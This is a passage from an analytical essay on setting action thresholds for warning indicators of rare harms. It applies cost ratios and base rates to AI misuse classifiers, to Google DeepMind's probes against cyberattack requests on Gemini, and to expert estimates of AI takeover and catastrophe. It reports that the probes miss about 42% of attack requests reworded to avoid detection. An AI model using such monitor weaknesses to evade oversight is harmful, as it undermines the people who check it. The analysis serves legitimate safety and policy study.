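The probability of harm is 1 in 102 when the classifier from the first section flags a conversation, and only about 1 in 990,000 when it doesn't. The classifier is useful only if the action threshold lies between these two probabilities, which means a cost ratio between 101 and about 990,000. At a lower ratio the developer should ignore the alarms, and at a higher one the developer should respond to every conversation, flagged or not.

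A medical text from the National Academies Press gives an example in which a patient has a 98% chance of disease after an abnormal exercise test and a 76% chance after a normal one. If a doctor would treat at either probability, there is no point in doing the test.

Tests also cost something to run, which narrows the range of base rates at which they are useful. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two limits for the probability of disease before the test. Doctors should neither test nor treat below the lower limit, and should treat without testing above the upper one. For the classifier with a cost ratio of 1,000, the limits are base rates of about 1 in 99,000 and 1 in 11 if running it is free. If checking a conversation costs a tenth as much as responding to an alarm, the lower limit rises to about 1 in 9,000, so the classifier would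 not be worth running at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

These limits assume a fixed trigger. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, points out that many tests give a continuous result and that the best cutoff depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Threshold models that ignore this recommend too little testing, because a test that is useless at one cutoff may be useful at another.

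In the second section's invented example, a model that set off a capability test had about a 1 in 1,200 chance of causing a catastrophe, and a model that passed had about a 1 in 39,000 chance. Suppose that pausing a model's release costs $100 million and would prevent half the loss. Under this rule, the test affects the decision only if the catastrophe would cost between about $240 billion and $7.8 trillion. Below that range, even an alarm doesn't justify a pause, and above it the developer should pause every model, including those that pass. Someone who expects a catastrophe to cause a very large loss therefore needs a test that hardly ever misses a dangerous model, because otherwise a pass doesn't lower the probability enough to change the decision.

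Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, imagines a regulator who thinks a model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable, and that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. To justify release, a test with no harmful answers must cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 100, and an acceptable one to 1 in 200, this takes 915 prompts. If the rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, it takes 92,097. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so for harms that rare, a clean result on any of them could not justify release to this regulator.

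### Why accuracy misleads

From March to May 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, ran an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. He forecast, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured a tornado. He published the results that year, and *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) combines them in one table.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
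| Forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the percentage of correct forecasts, which was 96.6% overall. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. That strategy would have produced 51 errors, compared with Finley's 95.

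But the constant forecast never warns anyone. Finley's warnings were true 28% of the time, although tornadoes occurred in only 1.8% of the cases he forecast, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 21. His forecasts would have been useful to anyone whose action threshold was between 28% and 0.85%, the chance of a tornado when he forecast none. Those thresholds suit people for whom a miss is between about 2.6 and 117 times as bad as a false alarm. A family that could reach its cellar in a minute was probably better off with his forecasts, despite the 72 false alarms. In its guide to checking forecasts, CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, similarly argues that it may be right to forecast a rare event such as airport fog too often on purpose when a miss has serious consequences.

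Accuracy, like Meehl and Rosen's standard for an efficient test, counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If they are equally bad, an alarm should trigger action only when the event is at least 50% likely given the alarm. Alarms for rare events almost never meet that threshold, so the most accurate policy is usually never to raise one.

Accuracy is still a popular measure. Flores and colleagues used a language model to analyse 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure of yes-or-no classifiers at two of them, ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. More than half of the papers at those two conferences used it.

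### F1, Youden's index and net benefit

Researchers who distrust accuracy often turn to other single scores, but these also hide an assumption about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. The F1 score ignores harmless cases that the indicator correctly did not flag. Gilbert proposed a similar score for Finley's tornado forecasts, the number of hits divided by the number of occasions when a tornado was either forecast or observed, which is 28 / 123, or 0.23. This ratio and F1 always rank forecasts in the same order. Gilbert rejected his own ratio, writing that it "falls far short of a just measure of success," because it goes up or down with how common the event is.

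Youden's index is the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed the same formula in 1884, also in response to Finley, whose forecasts score 0.52. Maximising the index means lowering the trigger for as long as the sensitivity rises faster than the false-positive rate, which is down to the score where the likelihood ratio is 1. The probability of the event at that score equals the base rate, so the base rate becomes the implicit action threshold, regardless of how much harm misses and false alarms do. For an event with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, maximising Youden's index means treating a miss as 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm. For an event a hundred times rarer, the factor is about a million.

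In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 measures. They asked whether each one gives its best expected score to correct probabilities, and whether it either leaves out costs or handles them properly. Only F1 failed on both counts. They call choosing a threshold by Youden's index inconsistent with decision theory.

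Net benefit makes the cost ratio explicit. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced it to judge medical prediction models by their consequences. It counts true alarms and subtracts false ones, after dividing the false ones by the cost ratio:

net benefit = (true alarms − false alarms / R) / all cases.

Never raising an alarm has a net benefit of zero. An indicator is worth using if its net benefit is higher than both zero and the net benefit of responding to every case. In 1884, Peirce wrote down a formula for the average profit per forecast. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* shows that dividing this formula by the profit from a true alarm gives net benefit.

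The next table compares the four measures on the invented classifier with scores from 0 to 1. It assumes a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, and a cost ratio of 1,000.

| Trigger | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | Youden's index | Net benefit per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fire | 0 | 0 | **99.99%** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 1,000 | 99.90% | **0.087** | 0.499 | 49 |
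| 0.7 | 80 | 10,999 | 98.90% | 0.014 | 0.789 | **69** |
| 0.5 | 92 | 50,995 | 94.90% | 0.004 | **0.869** | 41 |

Each of the four measures gives a different trigger. Only net benefit gives 0.7, the same trigger as the likelihood-ratio rule, because it is the only one that uses the cost ratio.

To use net benefit, somebody has to state a cost ratio, and experts may disagree about it. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and helps surgeons choose between conservative and more extensive surgery. Many experts recommend a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. When the model's developers asked clinicians in different countries, the answers ranged from 5% to 40%, which correspond to cost ratios from 19 down to 1.5. To deal with such disagreement,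 Vickers and Elkin plotted net benefit at every plausible threshold, in what they called a decision curve. If one model has the highest curve over the whole range, experts can choose it without agreeing on a threshold.

ADNEX passed this test against both simple policies, operating extensively on everyone and on no one, at all thresholds from 5% to 40%. At 10%, it flagged 414 of 434 malignant tumours and 164 of 460 benign ones. Subtracting a ninth of the false alarms from the cancers found gives a score of about 396. The same calculation gives about 383 for operating extensively on everyone. The model's advantage is equivalent to finding 13 more cancers among the 894 women with no extra unnecessary operations.

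### The cost ratio hidden in Google DeepMind's probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, January 2026) reports error rates for probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained the probes on the internal numbers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini for its users. The table gives the error rates of the probe they selected for further experiments.

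| Prompts | Type of error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short | False alarm | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, very long | False alarm | 1.23% |
| Harmless questions about security | False alarm | 6.71% |
| Harmless longer conversations about security | False alarm | 11.48% |
| Attack requests, short | Miss | 8.58% |
| Attack requests, very long | Miss | 3.03% |
| Attack requests spread over a conversation | Miss | 26.25% |
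| Attack requests reworded to avoid detection | Miss | 42.46% |

On short prompts, the probe caught 91.4% of attacks and flagged 0.7% of ordinary traffic, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 131. Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, asked to classify the same prompts, caught the same share of attacks and flagged 0.3% of ordinary traffic, but it costs more than 10,000 times as much to run.

Kramár and colleagues set the trigger by minimising a weighted sum of two error rates, measured on ordinary short prompts and short attack requests. They gave the false-positive rate a weight of 50 and the miss rate a weight of 5, explaining that they wanted to almost never flag ordinary prompts and that "true negatives are very rare". They presumably meant true positives, since attacks are the rare cases.

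A weight of ten to one in favour of avoiding false alarms may look as if the team considered a false alarm worse than a missed attack. But the weights apply to rates, and the two rates are shares of groups of very different sizes. If b is the base rate and m is the miss rate, the average cost per prompt, measured in false alarms, is

(1 − b) × f + b × m × R.

The weight on f is therefore (1 − b) / (b × R) times the weight on m, which is the odds against an attack divided by the cost ratio. Setting this to 10 gives

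R = (odds against an attack) / 10.

| Base rate of attacks | Implied cost ratio | Implied action threshold | PPV on short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 100 | 1% | 11.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.013% |

If 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack request, the weights imply that missing one is as bad as flagging 1,000 ordinary prompts. If the figure is 1 in 1,000,000, missing one is as bad as flagging 100,000. If each false alarm takes a programmer one minute, missing an attack request is as bad as losing about two working days in the first case and nearly a working year in the second. Either judgement could be reasonable, since most attack requests probably lead to no damage but a few could lead to a great deal. The choice of weights doesn't show which judgement the team had in mind.

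A developer with a cost ratio in mind should change the weights when the base rate changes. Suppose the true cost ratio is 1,000 but only 1 prompt in 1,000,000 is an attack request. The weight on the false-positive rate should then be 1,000 times the weight on the miss rate, instead of ten times. In a million prompts, the probe at its published trigger would catch 0.91 attack requests on average, which would prevent as much harm as 914 false alarms cause, but it would raise about 7,000 false alarms. Acting on its alarms would do more harm than good, unless the action did much less harm in a false alarm than the cost ratio assumes.

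The team first weighted false positives on ordinary traffic 50 times as heavily as misses, which implies a cost ratio one-fifth as large. With those weights, the probe flagged only 0.21% of short ordinary prompts, but it missed 16.7% of short attack requests and 69.6% of the reworded ones. The team judged these miss rates far too high and changed the weights. On short prompts, the probe then caught another 8.1% of the attack requests and flagged another 0.49% of the ordinary prompts. If 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack request, that is about 600 extra false alarms for each extra attack request caught. At 1 in 1,000,000, it is about 60,000.

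Kramár and colleagues compared finished probes using a score that gives false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of only 2. They considered occasional false alarms on these questions acceptable. If such a false alarm does as much harm as one on any other harmless prompt, this weight is right only when there is about one security question for every 25 ordinary prompts. If security questions are more common, or if being flagged harms security professionals more than other users, the weight is too low.

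### When review capacity sets the trigger

Teams often set a trigger without calculating a threshold. If a team has enough reviewers for a fixed number of cases per day, it sets the trigger where the indicator produces that many alarms. Flores and colleagues distinguish decisions with a shared limit, such as a hospital's fixed number of intensive-care beds, from independent ones, in which responding to one case doesn't limit the response to another.

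If the number of reviews is fixed, the best policy is to review the cases with the highest probability of harm, whatever the cost ratio. The cost ratio doesn't affect which indicator is best either. With the number of alarms fixed, each additional true alarm replaces a false one, so PPV, sensitivity and net benefit all rank indicators in the same order.

But a developer can still use the cost ratio to check whether it has the right review capacity. Suppose the invented classifier's developer can review 1,050 of a million conversations a day, just enough to cover every score above 0.9. Conversations scoring from 0.7 to 0.9 have a 0.3% chance of harm. With a cost ratio of 1,000, reviewing one of them prevents about three times as much harm as it costs, so the developer should hire more reviewers. A developer with capacity for 50,000 reviews would have too much, because using it all would mean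 reading conversations that score below 0.7, where the harm a review prevents is worth only about 30% of its cost. The exception is when reviewers are already on the payroll and have nothing better to do. An extra review then costs almost nothing, so the action threshold falls.

A fixed number of alarms can also hide a rise in the danger. Suppose harmful conversations become ten times as common, rising from 100 to 1,000 per million. The number of conversations with scores above 0.9 rises from 1,050 to about 1,500, but the reviewers still read only 1,050. If they choose among these at random, they find about 350 harmful ones, so they catch 35% of the harmful conversations instead of 50%. The share of true alarms rises from 5% to 33%, but a team that doesn't track this share could miss the change because it handles the same number of alarms as before.

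Capacity limits make little sense for indicators that judge one model or one week at a time, because there is no queue of cases to rank. If a developer has enough staff to investigate one model a year, some model will always score highest, but it may be safe, and in another year three models may need investigating.

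## What if the base rate and the costs are unknown?

The calculations so far have assumed a tiny base rate and a known cost ratio. Nobody has measured either for AI catastrophes, and several prominent researchers think the base rate is not tiny.

### How likely do people think a catastrophe is?

In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave one of the highest short-term estimates of the risk of an AI takeover. He helped invent the method of training AI models on human feedback and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. In a podcast interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said a takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that the risk was significantly more than 10% if developers rush ahead without precautions. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him calling a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as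 possible, in a lecture the week before. By takeover he means that AI systems are in charge and people can no longer stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require it. He was speaking as a private citizen (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He considers the risk from existing models low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*).

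Larger groups usually give lower figures. In May and June 2026, AI experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median estimate was 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100 if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. In 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on forecasting questions), put it at 0.12%.

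Answers also depend on who gives them. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no time limit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these researchers with the audience of an event at Harvard, whose median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60%. People who attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most.

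A looser definition of catastrophe raises the estimates much further. The experts who gave a 1% to 5% chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2050 gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. But a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) explains. An indicator could have a high PPV for events of that size and a very low one for human extinction.

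Past accuracy doesn't show whether to believe superforecasters or AI experts. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast long-term risks. The median superforecaster gave a 0.01% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, and the median AI expert gave 0.35%. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had been resolved. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate and that both had underestimated AI progress. That is some reason to think their 2022 risk estimates were too low, but forecasting AI's abilities is different from forecasting what it will do with them.

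A base rate can also be estimated from history. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. For events that kill 10%, the rate is about 0.2% a year. All the events were wars, famines or epidemics, and no technology has caused one by its mere presence. The essay still treats AI as a possible cause, because AI can copy itself like a pathogen and coordinate like an army. The median expert's 1% by 2030 under rapid progress also comes to about 0.2% a year, so that expert thinks AI alone would be about as dangerous in that scenario as all causes together have been since 1500. The historical record is no help with Hubinger's estimate, since people could not have recorded their own extinction.

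### One alarm, six base rates

Suppose an indicator fires in 80% of years with a catastrophe and 4% of years without one, for a likelihood ratio of 20. Its PPV is about 0.02% if the base rate is 1 in 100,000 a year, 2% if it is 1 in 1,000, and 69% if it is 1 in 10. The next table applies this indicator to the estimates above, with each estimate spread evenly over the years it covers.

| Who | Event | Estimate | Chance per year | PPV |
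|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | Existential catastrophe | 0.12% by 2100 | 1 in 64,000 | 0.03% |
| Median expert, slow progress | Over 10% of humanity dies | 0.08% by 2030 | 1 in 5,600 | 0.4% |
| Median expert, rapid progress | Over 10% of humanity dies | 1% by 2030 | 1 in 450 | 4% |
| Concerned group | Existential catastrophe | 20% by 2100 | 1 in 350 | 5% |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Over 10% in a decade | 1 in 95 | 17% |
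| Christiano | Takeover | About 10% in a year | 1 in 10 | 69% |

Spreading the risk evenly over time is crude. Hubinger expects the danger to come from future systems, so his figure for the coming year is presumably lower than 1 in 95. The estimates also concern different events. Even with generous allowances for both problems, the same alarm is almost certainly false on the sceptical group's estimate and probably true on Christiano's.

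Someone who can't decide between these estimates should average them, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. If 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 seem equally likely, the base rate is about 5% and the PPV is 51%. This PPV is higher than the 34% average of the two separate PPVs, because an alarm is evidence for the higher base rate.

A high estimate therefore greatly affects the base rate even for people who mostly reject it. Someone who gives Christiano's figure a 1% chance of being right, and otherwise believes the rate is 1 in 100,000, has a base rate of about 1 in 1,000.

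So it matters whether the high estimates deserve any weight. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, replied to Hubinger that nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and that no field has a track record of predicting one. Gold accepts that subjective probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs, but thinks that publishing them makes guesses look like expert measurements. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, counts "moderate probabilities of mass extinction" among the most extreme views of AI risk. Other researchers give far higher estimates than Hubinger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates up to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%, and warns that many of them have no time frame and that people mean different things by "doom".

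### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis calculates how high the base rate of catastrophe would have to be to justify a given response. Decision-makers then only have to judge whether the actual rate is above or below that figure, without putting a number on it.

The previous section's rule was to respond when the likelihood ratio, LR, exceeds the odds against the event divided by the cost ratio, R. The response therefore breaks even when the prior odds are 1 to R × LR, which is a base rate of

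1 / (1 + R × LR).

Suppose a government is considering a one-year halt to training more powerful models, which would cost $500 billion. The catastrophe would kill 800 million people, a tenth of humanity. At $1 million per death, roughly a tenth of the value US agencies use, the loss is $800 trillion. The halt would prevent a tenth of that loss on average, or $80 trillion.

The action threshold is $500 billion / $80 trillion, or 1 in 160, so R is 159. With a likelihood ratio of 20, the break-even base rate is 1 / (1 + 159 × 20), or about 1 in 3,200.

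Above a second break-even base rate, the government should halt training even if the indicator gives no warning. A year without a warning has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.96, or about 0.21, since the indicator misses 20% of catastrophes and gives no warning in 96% of other years. Putting 0.21 into the formula gives a break-even base rate of about 1 in 34. The indicator can affect the decision only if the base rate is between 1 in 3,200 and 1 in 34.

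| Response | Cost | Loss prevented | Respond to an alarm above | Respond without one above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better security and monitoring | $2 billion | 1% | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 830 |
| One-year halt | $500 billion | 10% | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 34 |
| One-year halt, if it costs more | $5 trillion | 10% | 1 in 300 | 1 in 4 |

If the halt costs $500 billion, the sceptical group and the median expert who expects slow progress should ignore the alarm. The median expert who expects rapid progress, the concerned group and Hubinger should halt training if the alarm goes off, and Christiano should halt it whether or not the alarm goes off. If the halt costs $5 trillion, only Hubinger and Christiano should halt training, and only after an alarm. Every estimate in the earlier table is high enough to justify better security after an alarm.

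These figures also bear on Gold's objection. Someone who ignores an alarm when better security would cost only $2 billion is acting as if the base rate were below 1 in 80,000, or as if the other inputs were wrong. Declining to publish a probability may be wise, but the decision still depends on one.

The other inputs are the weak points, and I invented all of them. I also used the same loss for every event, although extinction would kill ten times as many people. The share of the loss that a halt would prevent is perhaps the hardest input to guess. Christiano argues that if companies slowed down with their current security, a rival could steal their models or methods and race ahead. If theft reduced the share prevented from 10% to 1%, the $500 billion halt would need a base rate of 1 in 300, the same as if it cost ten times as much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum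 and colleagues, 2026) lists estimating severity and likelihood, and deciding how much risk to accept, among the field's unsolved problems.

### Acting early or weighing each case

People who favour early action often point out that a government can end a halt but cannot undo an extinction. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a formal version of this argument in 1974. If one choice is permanent and better information is coming, keeping the other choice open has a value that a simple comparison of average costs leaves out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for a coordinated halt before anyone builds superintelligence, citing Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training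 algorithms until their security is better, which he thinks could take six to 12 months.

People who prefer to weigh each case reply that needless intervention can also do permanent harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, forecasters expected rapid progress to bring more than a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can currently eradicate, and a 10-year rise in life expectancy. Deaths caused by delaying treatments are permanent too. Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a rule against any step that might cause serious harm also forbids the precautions, because they carry risks too. He did accept a narrower principle of precaution for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

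Break-even analysis can also count deaths. Suppose a one-year halt causes a million deaths by delaying medicine, and averts on average a tenth of the deaths in a catastrophe that would otherwise kill 800 million. The action threshold is then 1 in 80, and after an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 20 the break-even base rate is about 1 in 1,600. The median expert's estimate of the base rate is below that figure under slow progress and above it under rapid progress. The higher estimate is the fairer one to use, since the medical gains also depend on rapid progress. With that estimate, halting after an alarm saves lives on average, but it would not if the delay caused ten million deaths.

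Irreversibility, then, is a reason to give a loss more weight, whether the loss comes from a catastrophe or from the response to a warning. It favours precaution most clearly when the response is easy to reverse and the delay is short. A halt that lasts for decades, or that lets less careful developers take the lead, is also hard to reverse.

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, written by about 100 experts with Bengio as chair, calls the problem of when to act the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on early, limited evidence may impose measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to prepare. The report describes one approach, which is to agree in advance on measures that take effect when new evidence of risk appears. This saves time after an alarm, but someone still has to decide how much evidence should trigger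 the measures.

### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

The action threshold falls as the possible loss grows, so a large enough loss seems to justify a response at any probability. In a 2013 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the Earth could support at least 10^16 future human lives. If extinction counts as the loss of all of them, a halt that causes a million deaths and prevents a tenth of the loss has an action threshold of one in a billion. The government should then halt training even without an alarm if the base rate is above about 1 in 208 million. The sceptical group's estimate is more than 3,000 times higher. So under every estimate in the table, the government should halt training every year and has no use for an indicator.

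This argument matters for people who think a catastrophe is very unlikely. Christiano and Hubinger don't need it, because their estimates can justify expensive responses even when only present lives count. The same argument can also be used against halting. A halt might slightly increase the chance of extinction, for example by delaying a defence against some future pandemic, and with 10^16 lives at stake, a change of one in a billion in either direction would outweigh the million lives. Nobody can estimate such small changes, so vast stakes alone don't show whether halting is better than continuing.

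One reply is to cap the stakes. If the largest loss that counts is the death of all 8 billion people now alive, the same halt has an action threshold of 1 in 800. The indicator then matters again for base rates between about 1 in 16,000 and 1 in 170. But this cap gives no weight to future generations, and any higher cap needs a reason for its level.

Another option is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring any chance below 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old will die within a day. The sceptical group could then ignore its yearly risk of 1 in 64,000 until an alarm raised it to about 1 in 3,200. But the answer depends on the length of the period. The group's figure for the whole period to 2100 is 0.12%, twelve times Buffon's limit, so a group that ignored the risk each year would be ignoring a total risk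 well above the limit. Aviation regulators take much smaller probabilities into account. They require catastrophic failures of large aircraft to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, because airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year.

A more practical reply is to compare only responses that a government could afford to repeat. A $500 billion halt every year is probably not one of them. Halting only after an alarm would cost about $20 billion a year on average, since the indicator fires in about 4% of years. Within a fixed budget, the size of the loss doesn't affect how the responses compare, because it multiplies the benefit of every response to the same danger equally. In the example above, better security prevents 1% of the loss for $2 billion, while the halt prevents 10% for $500 billion. Security therefore prevents 25 times as much per dollar, whether the loss is 800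 million lives or 10^16. But how large the budget should be still depends on the size of the loss.

Philosophers have not found a rule that avoids all these difficulties. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas prove that every way of ranking uncertain prospects has at least one of three unwelcome features. Some rankings recommend giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of a vast one. Some allow people to refuse an arbitrarily large possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The rest sometimes rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

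## How have other fields used indicators that are usually wrong?

Security officers, psychiatrists, central bankers, seismologists and astronomers all deal with warnings of rare events, and most of those warnings are false. Some of these fields have found good uses for them. Others have acted as if a doubtful alarm proved there was danger or a doubtful all-clear proved there was none.

### Polygraph tests for spies

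A polygraph, or lie detector, records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. The US Department of Energy used it to screen laboratory staff for spies, and a committee of scientists reviewed the evidence. In the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the committee calculated what would happen if 10,000 employees took the test and 10 of them were spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the evidence supports. (The index is the same measure as the AUROC of the deception probe in the second section.)

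| Trigger | Spies who fail the test | Loyal employees who fail | PPV | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% | 5 |
| Strict | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% | 51 |

The strict setting classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but eight of the ten spies pass. Passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly.

The strict setting is better than no test if missing a spy is more than about 20 times as bad as wrongly suspecting a loyal employee. The sensitive setting catches six more spies but adds 1,559 false alarms, so it is the better choice only if missing a spy is more than about 260 times as bad. Accepting 260 false alarms to find one more spy is probably worthwhile if each one takes an investigator a day of checking someone's travel and bank records, but it is much harder to justify if each one means that a loyal scientist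 loses a job.

The committee advised any agency that used the test to treat a failure only as a reason for a detailed investigation, not as grounds for action against the employee. Doctors can screen with imperfect tests because they often have a more accurate test for the patients who screen positive. The committee pointed out that no such follow-up test exists for the polygraph, so investigators would have to separate the 8 spies from the 1,598 loyal employees by ordinary means.

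The committee also worried that managers who believe in the test may relax other security checks when employees pass. At the strict setting, a pass lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 0.1% to 0.08%. The Department of Energy's programme failed only a small percentage of the people it tested, so the committee expected it to miss most spies who didn't confess. The programme might still deter spying or prompt confessions, because those effects depend on what employees believe about the test.

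Even these figures rest on limited evidence. The committee drew on 57 studies, and all of them tested lies about a specific incident, typically a mock crime. In screening, the questions are vaguer and real spies have a reason to practise beating the test.

### Suicide prediction

About 1 in 7,000 Americans dies by suicide each year. Researchers have built many models that use health records to estimate who is most at risk. In 2019, Belsher and colleagues reviewed such models from five countries. According to *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt*, most of these models had good overall accuracy (0.80 or more), but for most of them no more than 1% of alarms were true. Some critics concluded that the models have little clinical value and may do more harm than good.

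Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, replied that critics pay too much attention to positive predictive value (PPV), and that the right threshold depends on the clinical context. They also prefer models that report each patient's probability over models that sort patients into high and low risk. A doctor can compare a patient's probability with the threshold for each possible response.

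As an example with invented costs, suppose 1% of alarms are true and each death prevented is worth $1 million, as in the previous section.

| | Phone call and safety plan | Month in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per patient | $200 | $30,000 |
| Share of deaths prevented | 10% | 30% |
| Action threshold | 0.2% | 10% |
| Cost for 1,000 alarms | $200,000 | $30 million |
| Deaths prevented | 1 | 3 |

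The phone call is worth making even though 99% of the alarms are false, but the hospital stay would be worthwhile only if at least 10% of the alarms were true. The table also leaves out the harm of holding someone in hospital against their will.

Since 2017, the US Department of Veterans Affairs has used a model in roughly this way. Its REACH VET programme flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest estimated suicide risk, and a clinician reviews their care and contacts them. In 2021, McCarthy and colleagues linked the programme to more outpatient care and fewer recorded suicide attempts but found no significant fall in deaths. The assumption that a call prevents 10% of deaths may therefore be too optimistic.

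Outreach can also help people whose alarms count as false. *Development of an early-warning system for high-risk patients for suicide attempt* found that most of its model's false positives had many strong risk factors, and recommended contacting them too. The model looked only one year ahead, and some of these patients may attempt suicide later. But it is still unclear how much such models improve care, and *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) describes their role as debated.

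### Financial crises

Economists build the policymaker's preferences into the choice of trigger. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, tested economic and financial data, such as measures of money and credit, as warnings of asset-price booms that end in serious economic damage. They used data from 18 OECD countries between 1970 and 2007. An indicator gives a signal when it passes a threshold, and the researchers ranked indicators with a loss function of this form:

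loss = θ × miss rate + (1 − θ) × false-positive rate.

The number θ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the policymaker dislikes missing a crisis compared with reacting to a false alarm. Never reacting has a loss of θ, and always reacting has a loss of 1 − θ. An indicator is useful only if its loss is lower than both.

Suppose that a crisis lies ahead in 5% of quarters, and that an invented indicator can have a low or a high trigger.

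| | Low trigger | High trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Crises caught | 80% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 10% |
| PPV | 12% | 21% |
| Loss if θ = 0.5 | **0.25** | 0.30 |
| Loss if θ = 0.3 | 0.27 | **0.22** |

A policymaker with a θ of 0.5 should choose the low trigger, and one with a θ of 0.3 should choose the high one. With either trigger, about 80% or more of the signals are false.

Like the weights on Google DeepMind's probes, these weights apply to error rates, so the implied severity of a miss relative to a false alarm is θ / (1 − θ) multiplied by the odds against a crisis, which here are 19 to 1. A policymaker with a θ of 0.5 therefore treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, even though the two weights are equal. With a θ of 0.3, a miss is still about eight times as bad, even though false alarms get the larger weight.

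Sarlin corrected this in *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems* (2013) by adding the base rate of crises to the loss function, so that the policymaker's preference applies to individual errors. The result for the invented indicator depends on the cost ratio as follows.

| Cost ratio | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 3.8 | Ignore the indicator |
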